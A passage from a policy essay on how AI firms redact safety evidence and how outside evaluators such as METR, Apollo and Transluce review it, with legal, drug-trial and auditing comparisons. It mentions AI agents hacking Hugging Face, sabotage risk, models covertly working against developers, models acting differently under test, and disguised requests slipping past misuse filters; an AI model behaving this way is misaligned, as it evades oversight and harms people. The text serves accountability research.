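| Danger if published | Yes | Someone could do harm with this detail that they could not do without it | That the danger exists, how large it is, and what the firm has done about it |
| Security of the firm's systems | Yes, while the defence is in use | An attacker who knew this detail would find it easier to get through | How well the defence performed |
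| Embarrassment | No | Nothing would be enough | Everything |

Commercial value is the weakest of the three valid grounds, because the firm benefits from the secrecy while outsiders bear the risk. The US Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 shows how to limit secrecy claimed on this ground. A factory may keep the exact name of a toxic chemical secret but must tell the public its general class. It must also justify the claim to the Environmental Protection Agency, including by showing that competitors could not identify the chemical by reverse engineering. A doctor treating someone exposed to the chemical can demand its name.

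A firm has a better claim to secrecy when disclosure would be dangerous than when it would only reveal a trade secret, because the secrecy then protects the same people to whom the firm owes its reasons. The firm still has to compare the detail with what is already available, since hiding a fact that appears in textbooks protects nobody. How long the secrecy should last depends on the danger. A software flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has fixed it, and security researchers commonly give a manufacturer 90 days before they publish. Instructions for making a pathogen more infectious may have to stay secret indefinitely.

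Security claims deserve some suspicion when a defence works only if its design stays secret. The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Some AI safeguards cannot meet that standard, because an attacker who knew exactly what a filter looks for could word a request to avoid it. A firm that relies on such a filter should say that its protection depends on secrecy, since a leak would increase the risk.

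Firms rarely say they are withholding information to avoid embarrassment. The American executive order on classified information forbids officials to classify anything to conceal a breach of the law or prevent embarrassment, but private firms have no equivalent rule. Managers can check their motives by asking whether they would withhold the same kind of information if it were favourable. For example, a company that advertises its good scores on a test cannot plausibly call a bad score on the same test a trade secret.

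Privacy can also justify removals, but firms can usually protect it by deleting names.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell these grounds apart, as with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which put the acceleration of its research at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) suggests that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Outsiders cannot know why the public version was more definite. But a rival could copy little from a company's doubt about its own estimate, so commercial value is a poor explanation for leaving that doubt out.

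### A procedure for deciding what to remove

Trade secrets are hard to handle when the information needed to judge a danger is also valuable to a rival. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, quotes a person familiar with talks between AI companies and evaluators who described this overlap as a cause of disputes and redactions. A firm can reduce the overlap by working through six steps in order.

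1. List every piece of evidence that the people making the decision relied on, including anything the public report does not mention.
2. Mark the items that the conclusion depends on. An item is decisive if a careful reader who lacked it would no longer have enough reason to accept the conclusion.
3. For each item that somebody wants to withhold, name the ground, then try to publish a summary, a range or the full item at a later date.
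4. Redact only what remains, and mark each gap where it occurs in the text.
5. Publish a redaction statement, a notice of what the firm removed, why, and whether the conclusions depend on it.
6. Show the full text to an outsider who can say publicly whether the statement is accurate.

The second step, judging whether each item is decisive, has to come before any discussion of secrecy, because people who know that an item will be withheld from the public version have a motive to call it unimportant. It also helps if someone other than the person who wants the item withheld makes that judgment.

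Each of the substitutes in the third step can mislead. A summary can leave out the uncertainty or the worst result. A range can be so wide that readers can't tell whether the firm met its own limit. If the published limit is 5 and the measurement is 3.9, "between 3 and 4.5" shows that the firm met the limit, but "between 3 and 6" does not. A rival may also be able to work out the secret by combining several ranges. Delaying publication works well for a flaw under repair, provided the firm names a latest publication date. But it doesn't help anyone who wanted to object before the release, so if the firm cannot reverse the release, delaying decisive evidence amounts to withholding it.

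### An invented example with twelve items

Suppose the developer of the invented break-in trial, which had set itself a 5-point limit, now assembles its whole file for the release.

| Item of evidence | Decisive? | Ground for withholding | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and results of the trial with 2,000 volunteers | Yes | None | Everything |
| Anonymous records of each volunteer's attempt | No | None | Everything |
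| Scores on four public hacking tests | No | None | Everything |
| Number of jailbreaks found, and time taken to repair them | Yes | None | Everything |
| Results of the pilot with 40 customers | Yes | None | Everything except names |
| Survey of which pilot customers could use a restricted version | No | None | Everything except names |
| Three experts' estimates of how many untrained attackers exist | No | None | Everything |
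| Minutes recording two reviewers' objections | No | None | Everything except names |
| Log of a nine-hour failure of the misuse filter during the pilot | No | Embarrassment, which is not valid | Everything |
| Wording of two jailbreaks that worked | No | Danger if published | Full text by 1 June |
| The filter's rules, and its results for each type of disguised request | Yes | Security of the firm's systems | The overall result and a minimum for every type |
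| Training record for the six weeks after the trial | Yes | Commercial value | An upper limit on the extra training |

People inside the company would argue most about the log of the filter's failure. A manager might call it a security matter, but the company publishes it because the engineers have repaired the fault, so an attacker could learn nothing useful from it.

The filter's results for each type of disguise matter most because an average can hide a serious weakness. The developer tested the filter on 5,000 harmful requests, 250 for each of 20 types of disguise, and it blocked 97% and missed 150. If 140 of those misses were of a single type, that disguise would have worked 56% of the time, and attackers would soon find it. Publishing all 20 results would show attackers which disguise to try. The developer can instead publish a minimum block rate that holds for every type.

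The training record is decisive because the volunteers used an earlier version of the model. If six more weeks of training had made the model much better at hacking, the trial would be weak evidence about the version on sale. To judge this, readers need some idea of how much changed, but they don't need the training methods.

The redaction statement might read as follows.

> We relied on 12 pieces of evidence for this release. We have published nine in full, apart from the names of staff and customers, and removed material from three. Two of the three are decisive. Without them, a reader cannot confirm that the added risk stays below our 5-point limit. The first decisive piece covers our filter (page 14). We removed the filter's rules and its results for each of 20 types of disguised request, because attackers could use them to pick the disguise most likely to work. The filter blocked 97%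 of 5,000 test requests and at least 90% of every type. We will publish the full results when we replace the filter. The second decisive piece is the training record (page 22). We removed the data and methods we used in the six weeks between the trial and the release, because competitors could copy them. This training used less than 5% of the computing power we have spent on the model. On each of four public hacking tests, the version on sale scored no more than 2 points above the trial version. The third piece, which is not decisive, describes two jailbreaks (page 17). We removed their wording because it still works on other companies' models. We have repaired our own model and will publish the wording by 1 June. We have removed nothing else. An outside laboratory has read the full text and will publish its own opinion of this statement.

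A critic can still point out that six weeks of training on well-chosen data can improve a model a great deal at little cost, so the 5% figure is weak evidence that the model barely changed. The hacking scores are better evidence, and the critic can check them by running the same tests. The developer will be most tempted to drop the sentence admitting that two removals are decisive, because it shows where the public argument is incomplete.

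### Two sets of redactions at Anthropic

METR has now commented on Anthropic's redactions in two very different cases. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned the danger that a Claude model might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the version it meant to publish, and asked for public comment on the difference. METR applied four tests:

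- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much;
- whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly;
- whether the removals struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
- whether any removal was material to METR's own disagreements with the report.

The removals were fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains models, how its models differ between generations, and how far its internal research has progressed. Anthropic marked each gap where it occurred, and METR confirmed this so that readers could be confident the rest of the text was intact. Anthropic cited misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR agreed that the material fit these categories, thought publishing it would plausibly help competitors, and judged the removals justified on balance.

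METR also asked for a summary of one decisive part. Anthropic's argument depended on ruling out a dramatic jump in ability from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, and again from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute, which measures how much computing a model would have needed if training methods had not improved, but it did not disclose the estimate itself. Readers therefore could not tell how strong the evidence was, and a range would have helped them judge. METR's agreement that the report's conclusion extended to Opus 4.1 rested on the redacted information.

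Anthropic's next risk report, from February 2026, had no redactions for METR to comment on, but that did not make it more open. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could see only in summary. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying material was appropriate. A company can avoid redactions by leaving secrets out of the report, so the procedure starts with a list of the evidence rather than a draft of the public text.

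The removals were far larger in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic redacted the evaluator's document rather than its own. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying it submitted a full report of about 100 pages. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

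Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the removals in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that revealing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, and said he thought the company had made the right call but was still weighing it.

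Both reasons are plausible, but because they support the same removals, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have withheld the material if only one applied. This matters because a danger to the public can outweigh readers' need for evidence more easily than a company's lead over its rivals can. McCandlish's argument is also stronger for some information than for other information. A description of the techniques behind the speed-up could help a rival directly, but the size of a measured gain gives a rival much less to copy, and Anthropic could report a range instead of the exact figure.

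METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the withheld items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR warned that some removals were hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to withhold. Anthropic also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen, and METR replaced it with a summary. thezvi quotes the list, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, staff numbers and the company's spending on AI agents.

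The table and the summary show readers which parts of the assessment they can examine and which they cannot. Readers can see METR's estimate that benchmark scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's own earlier figure, in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, was only 1.7 because METR's calculation included new models that the company had not yet released. The public therefore got a better estimate without seeing the secret data behind it.

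Readers are less able to judge whether the speed-up will continue. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident and that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The items Anthropic removed include the details behind this judgement.

METR acknowledged that the report did not achieve "transparency of evidence", because the public could not judge the withheld material, compare it with evidence from elsewhere, and reach its own conclusions. People had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Secrecy does more harm in such cases because other experts might have interpreted the same data differently.

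| | Sabotage report, 2025 | Research acceleration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose text Anthropic redacted | Its own | METR's |
| What it removed | Some technical details | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Reasons given | Misuse; commercial sensitivity | Commercial sensitivity; a roadmap for other developers |
| How readers learn of the gaps | Marks in the text, which METR confirmed | METR's table and notes in the text |
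| Do the conclusions depend on the removals? | In part, on comparisons between models | Yes, heavily |
| METR's assessment | Justified on balance | Readers must rely too much on METR |

As Brinsa points out, METR recorded Anthropic's reasons in the second case without endorsing them. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. thezvi also reads METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish, so publishing the withheld evidence may well have made the danger look greater. Secrecy can weaken a warning as well as hide a weakness in an argument that a product is safe.

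### What the law lets AI companies remove

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report for each new frontier model. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

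SB 53 does not include embarrassment among the permitted grounds for removing information. It lists those grounds separately, so a developer should not be able to satisfy the law with a general reference to sensitive information. But SB 53 requires less than METR's four tests. A developer protecting a real trade secret does not have to weigh it against the public's need to know or say whether its conclusions depend on what it removed.

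New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a similar list of grounds for redaction, which also covered the privacy of employees and customers. That version let the attorney general and state homeland security officials see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Amendments agreed with the governor then rewrote much of the Act, including its approach to redactions, along the lines of California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

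Under the EU code, the safety frameworks and model reports that signatories send the AI Office must be unredacted, subject to national security laws, and the AI Act binds the officials who read them to confidentiality. Signatories may leave out of any public summary whatever would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code doesn't require them to mark or explain the gaps. European readers can take some comfort from knowing that a public body has seen the full report, while Californian readers get an explanation of the removals but no assurance that any official has checked it.

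A company could satisfy all three by publishing one redaction statement that meets the Californian standard. It could also say whether each redaction affects the conclusion, which none of the three requires.

### How European drug regulators opened trial reports

A similar dispute arose in medicine over clinical study reports, the detailed accounts of drug trials that companies submit to regulators. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) long treated them as confidential. In 2007, two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre asked for the reports on two slimming drugs, and the agency refused, citing the companies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman examined the documents, found no commercially confidential information in them, and criticised the refusal. The agency agreed to release the reports in 2010.

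The influenza drug Tamiflu showed why access to full trial reports mattered. Governments had stockpiled it partly because of a company-funded analysis of ten trials, most of which no journal had published in full. Reviewers from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, spent years obtaining the full reports. In 2014 they concluded that the drug shortened symptoms in adults by less than a day and found no reliable evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

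That year the agency adopted a policy of publishing the reports itself for newly assessed medicines, and the first appeared in 2016. A company can propose removals, but it must justify each one, and the agency decides. Over the first year, by the agency's count, removals for commercial reasons affected about 0.01% of 1.3 million published pages. Companies also sued and lost. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice refused to presume that study reports are confidential, so a company has to show specifically how publishing a given passage would harm it. The agency suspended most publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed it in stages.

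AI companies have a better case for secrecy than drug companies did. Patents protect a drug after its trial results are public, and EU law also prevents rivals, for several years, from using those results to get their own copies approved. A developer that publishes its training methods has no comparable protection. Publishing those methods could also help someone cause harm, which a trial report usually would not.

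The comparison is still useful on the burden of proof. Drug companies had insisted that whole documents were confidential, but most of that claim disappeared once they had to defend each passage to an outside decision-maker. Nobody knows whether AI companies' claims would shrink as much, and no AI regulator yet applies such a test to what the public may read.

### Whether publicity can survive decisive secrets

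Some firms will complete the procedure and still find that their conclusion depends on evidence they cannot safely publish. It is disputed whether such a firm can meet the publicity condition.

On the strict answer, a public justification cannot rest on secret evidence, since Daniels allowed no secrets where justice is involved. If the decisive evidence is hidden, the public has to trust the firm, or an evaluator the firm admitted, and public reasons were meant to make that trust unnecessary. Lazar's example of secretly appointed litter constables has the same defect. Secrecy may be right in such a case, but a firm with a good excuse for not meeting the publicity condition has still not met it. It should then choose a form of release that the public evidence can support on its own.

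The more permissive answer is that a firm meets the condition if it states its whole argument, identifies the evidence it withholds, and lets a competent outsider confirm that evidence. The condition requires decisions and their rationales to be public, but does not say that all the evidence must be. Very few people can evaluate a biological weapons trial even with all the data, so most readers rely on experts. A hospital committee can likewise explain why it refuses to fund a treatment without publishing patients' records.

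The permissive answer is right that most people rely on experts, but it leaves out who chooses them. Any expert can examine public evidence, including those the firm would never invite, while only people approved by the firm or a regulator can examine secret evidence. The disagreement is therefore about whether publicity exists to give the public a reliable verdict or to let anyone contest it. Giving a few trusted experts access may produce a reliable verdict, but it cannot let everyone contest it.

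British courts faced a version of this problem with control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects partly on the basis of secret intelligence. A security-cleared special advocate could see the secret evidence and argue for the suspect, but could not discuss it with the suspect. In 2009 the House of Lords, following the European Court of Human Rights, held that the suspect also had to know enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. A hearing was unfair if the suspect was told only general assertions and the decision rested decisively on secret material, even though the advocate had seen everything.

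The same rule would suit product releases. A firm may withhold decisive evidence and still meet the publicity condition if it publishes enough of the substance for a critic to reply specifically. The hypothetical developer meets the condition because a critic can reply that a small amount of training might greatly improve a model, and can test this on the released version. METR's estimate of how fast benchmark scores are rising also meets it. METR's judgement about future bottlenecks fails because readers know only the conclusion and how unsure METR was of it.

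A firm that cannot publish even that much should say that it has not met the condition and narrow the release. It could, for example, limit access to hospitals or government agencies that can read the withheld evidence in confidence before they accept the product. Other people whom those customers might endanger still could not read that evidence, so the firm would have to show from public evidence alone that the narrower release puts few outsiders at risk.

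## Having outsiders check the evidence kept from the public

A firm that cannot safely publish decisive evidence can show it to someone outside the company. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the AI developers' industry body, distinguishes two kinds of outside review. In confirmation, outsiders examine how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In the other kind, they apply their own methods. In the invented break-in trial, a reviewer doing confirmation would read the training record and the filter's results for all 20 types of disguise. A reviewer using independent methods would run new attacks on the filter, and might find a danger that the developer never tested for.

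Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, give two reasons for outside checks on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years, and AI developers face similar incentives. Even an honest developer is unlikely to find every important flaw in a system whose inner workings nobody understands well.

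Outside review cannot fully replace publication, because readers must trust the reviewer's opinion when other experts cannot examine the evidence. How much a favourable report should reassure them depends on whether the reviewer would have found and reported a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 safety arguments contain a serious flaw, and that reviewers never raise false alarms. A reviewer with good access finds 16 of the 20 flaws, so 4 of the 84 arguments that receive favourable reports are flawed, or about 5%. A reviewer with poor access finds only 4 flaws, so 16 of the 96 favourable reports are wrong, or about 17%, which is little better than the 20% expected without review. If the reviewer has good access but the firm can remove half of the findings, 12 of 92 favourable reports are wrong, or about 13%. Readers therefore need to know the terms of a review as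 well as its verdict.

### Who chooses the reviewer and who pays

Anderljung and colleagues say that a developer that wants independent scrutiny has to give up some control over who the reviewers are and what they earn, what they study and how, what they can see, and what happens to their results. AI companies still control most of these.

In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside Anthropic. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and that the companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment. Accenture could lose money if a Faculty finding hurt Anthropic's sales,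 though nothing shows that the deal has affected Faculty's judgement.

Choosing a non-profit reviewer removes only part of the problem. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever controls access can effectively veto the review. A company that dislikes a report can simply not invite the reviewer back.

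Anderljung and colleagues suggest hiring several competing teams and paying more to those that expose flaws. Companies have good reason to screen people who will see their secrets, but they could reduce suspicion about the screening by publishing how many proposed reviewers they rejected and why.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack that compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, investigated at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts of what the agents did, and received a more complete set only on the last visit.

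Reviewers can notice missing evidence only if they know roughly what should be there. A company can help by giving them, on the first day, a list of every relevant record it holds and a named manager's signed statement that the list is complete.

The investigators also lacked time to read everything. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

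OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They admitted that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

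Their worry was reasonable, because a harsh report that ended such inquiries could leave the public knowing less. But it means that OpenAI's freedom to refuse the next review influenced this one, whatever the contract said. Changes of emphasis and tone matter too, since many readers remember little of a technical report except how alarmed its writers were. Readers can learn from the admission that they should allow for this influence, but not how large it was. A reviewer can help them further by publishing a list of the changes it made at the company's request.

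### The dispute over editorial control

METR's early work had even less public value, because the companies controlled what came out of it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asks people not to say that METR audited GPT-4 or Claude. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect release decisions. By June 2026 METR could publish a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text (METR, 2026).

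Both leading companies promised more that September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors also included time to fix problems before publication.

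Two people familiar with the private negotiations, however, told Reuters that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Other measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

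Each company disputed part of this account:

- Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models worked.
- OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

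Neither company gave up the power to remove confidential information, and a contract seen by Reuters barred an evaluator from publishing such information without the company's consent. The dispute is therefore largely about who decides what is confidential. Anthropic's exception for new evaluators raises a further problem. New evaluators are more likely to misunderstand the evidence, but they also have no track record that readers can use to judge their independence, so readers have the most reason to want their reports published without the company's approval.

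Companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But a company can protect its secrets without controlling a reviewer's conclusions. It can limit redactions to listed grounds, let the reviewer say which conclusions the redactions affect, and have a neutral person rule on disputed passages.

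Encryption can help too. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both sides approved the code before encrypted test questions and the model's weights entered a protected area of Google's hardware. Only the institute decrypted and graded the answers. This arrangement protects the model from copying and stops a developer from training on the questions. But the institute gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned only that such a test is possible.

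Evaluators responded to the companies with a public letter of minimum conditions, also in September. Its signatories, more than 200 by October, included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The letter is not binding, so it depends on evaluators turning down work on worse terms, and a company that one evaluator refuses can look for another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed on 29 September, includes independent evaluation but does not set terms for it.

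### What OpenAI gave its four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named the four organisations that would begin the work.

| Assessor | What it will study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to |
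| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | One training run; a second, broader study of monitoring still awaits agreement |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are and what they miss | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

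METR had asked for more than OpenAI offered. In October it wrote that outsiders running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. It had also proposed a broad survey of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. OpenAI offered samples from one run: saved versions of the model, records of its training and tests, and monitoring data. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within those limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

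Starting small has some merit, since a deep study of one important run may teach more than a hurried survey. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But OpenAI selected the run, so a reassuring result would be weak evidence about the rest of its work. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee.

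The terms fall furthest short of the promise on access to employees. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee with a concern would have to raise it with OpenAI involved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues that conversations with staff show reviewers what they have overlooked.

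Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule is reasonable because one employee's recollection may be wrong, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate, awkward account out of the report if no other evidence exists. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

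OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, were closely involved with the Hugging Face report. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators. thezvi describes the stated reason as some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified, but colleagues may become more cautious with evaluators either way. A company can reduce that caution by stating in writing what employees may tell evaluators and promising not to punish honest mistakes about those limits.

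Some terms of OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research are good. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo has begun to use that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

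As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the largest gap for anyone judging a release decision. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform release decisions.

### Time, money and people

Outside reviewers need enough time to use the access they are given. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four. It narrowed its assessment to fit the time available. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of independent evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. A policy specialist at Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public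 release.

Anderljung and colleagues recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny or adversarial testing before deployment, which is how long OpenAI spent evaluating GPT-4. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which they attribute partly to certification rushed to keep pace with a competitor's deliveries. New models now arrive every few months, so a six-month wait would often last longer than a model stays at the frontier. A company can instead let reviewers work continuously, so that when a new model is ready they already know the company's systems and need to examine only what has changed.

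METR's reviews currently come out well after the reports they assess. METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May, and its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. These reviews can correct the record and improve the next report, but they came too late for people deciding on release day whether to accept the release.

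Funding for this work is growing. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for projects including risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of monitoring systems. By comparison, the British government gave its Frontier AI Taskforce £100 million in 2023. Small teams with inside access can achieve a good deal. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

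Few organisations can do such work, though, and some of the companies' conditions would further limit how much they can do. A rule against working inside two companies at once protects trade secrets, but it stops the best evaluators from comparing companies. Applying the rule to individual staff instead of whole organisations would do less damage.

### What financial auditing teaches

Financial auditors have long checked evidence that the public never sees. American companies that sell shares to the public must have an outside auditor examine their accounts, and investors rely on the auditor's opinion without reading the invoices behind it.

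The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Anderljung and colleagues attribute the auditing failure to Andersen's lack of independence from Enron's managers, its incentives not to criticise them, formulaic standards, and weak oversight of the auditor.

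Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also had a committee of independent directors choose each company's auditor, and it created a public board to inspect auditors' work. Separate American rules forbid financial auditors from having direct business relationships with their clients, so Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic would be a problem if Faculty were auditing Anthropic's accounts.

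The reforms alone did not make auditing reliable, and the audited company still pays the auditor. The public board found in its 2023 inspections that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it examined. Inspectors tend to choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. No equivalent body rechecks the work of AI evaluators.

AI companies could easily copy a rule that applies to American listed companies. A listed company that replaces its auditor must disclose any significant disagreement between them during the previous two years, and the old auditor must state whether it accepts that description. If AI companies promised the same whenever an evaluator stopped working with them, they would find it harder to drop a critic quietly.

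A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a deeper change to auditors' terms of work. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, had other people recheck some readings, and later rewarded accuracy. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Because several terms changed together, it is unclear which mattered most, but the experiment is still much better evidence than the Enron story that terms affect what auditors report.

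Judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke or checking accounts because evaluators have not agreed on what counts as a pass. Agreed rules would not be enough, because a product can behave differently during tests. Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them, and AI models increasingly recognise tests and may change their behaviour in response. A reviewer therefore needs records of a model's ordinary use as well as its test scores.

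### Questions for judging a review

Readers can ask the same questions about any outside review. The right-hand column gives the answers for the Transluce pilot, based on the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and, for the employees, on Mother Jones' account.

| Question | A strong answer | The Transluce pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer? | A regulator or independent panel | OpenAI, which must also approve each embedded staff member |
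| What does the reviewer gain from the firm? | Nothing, or only benefits that it discloses | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
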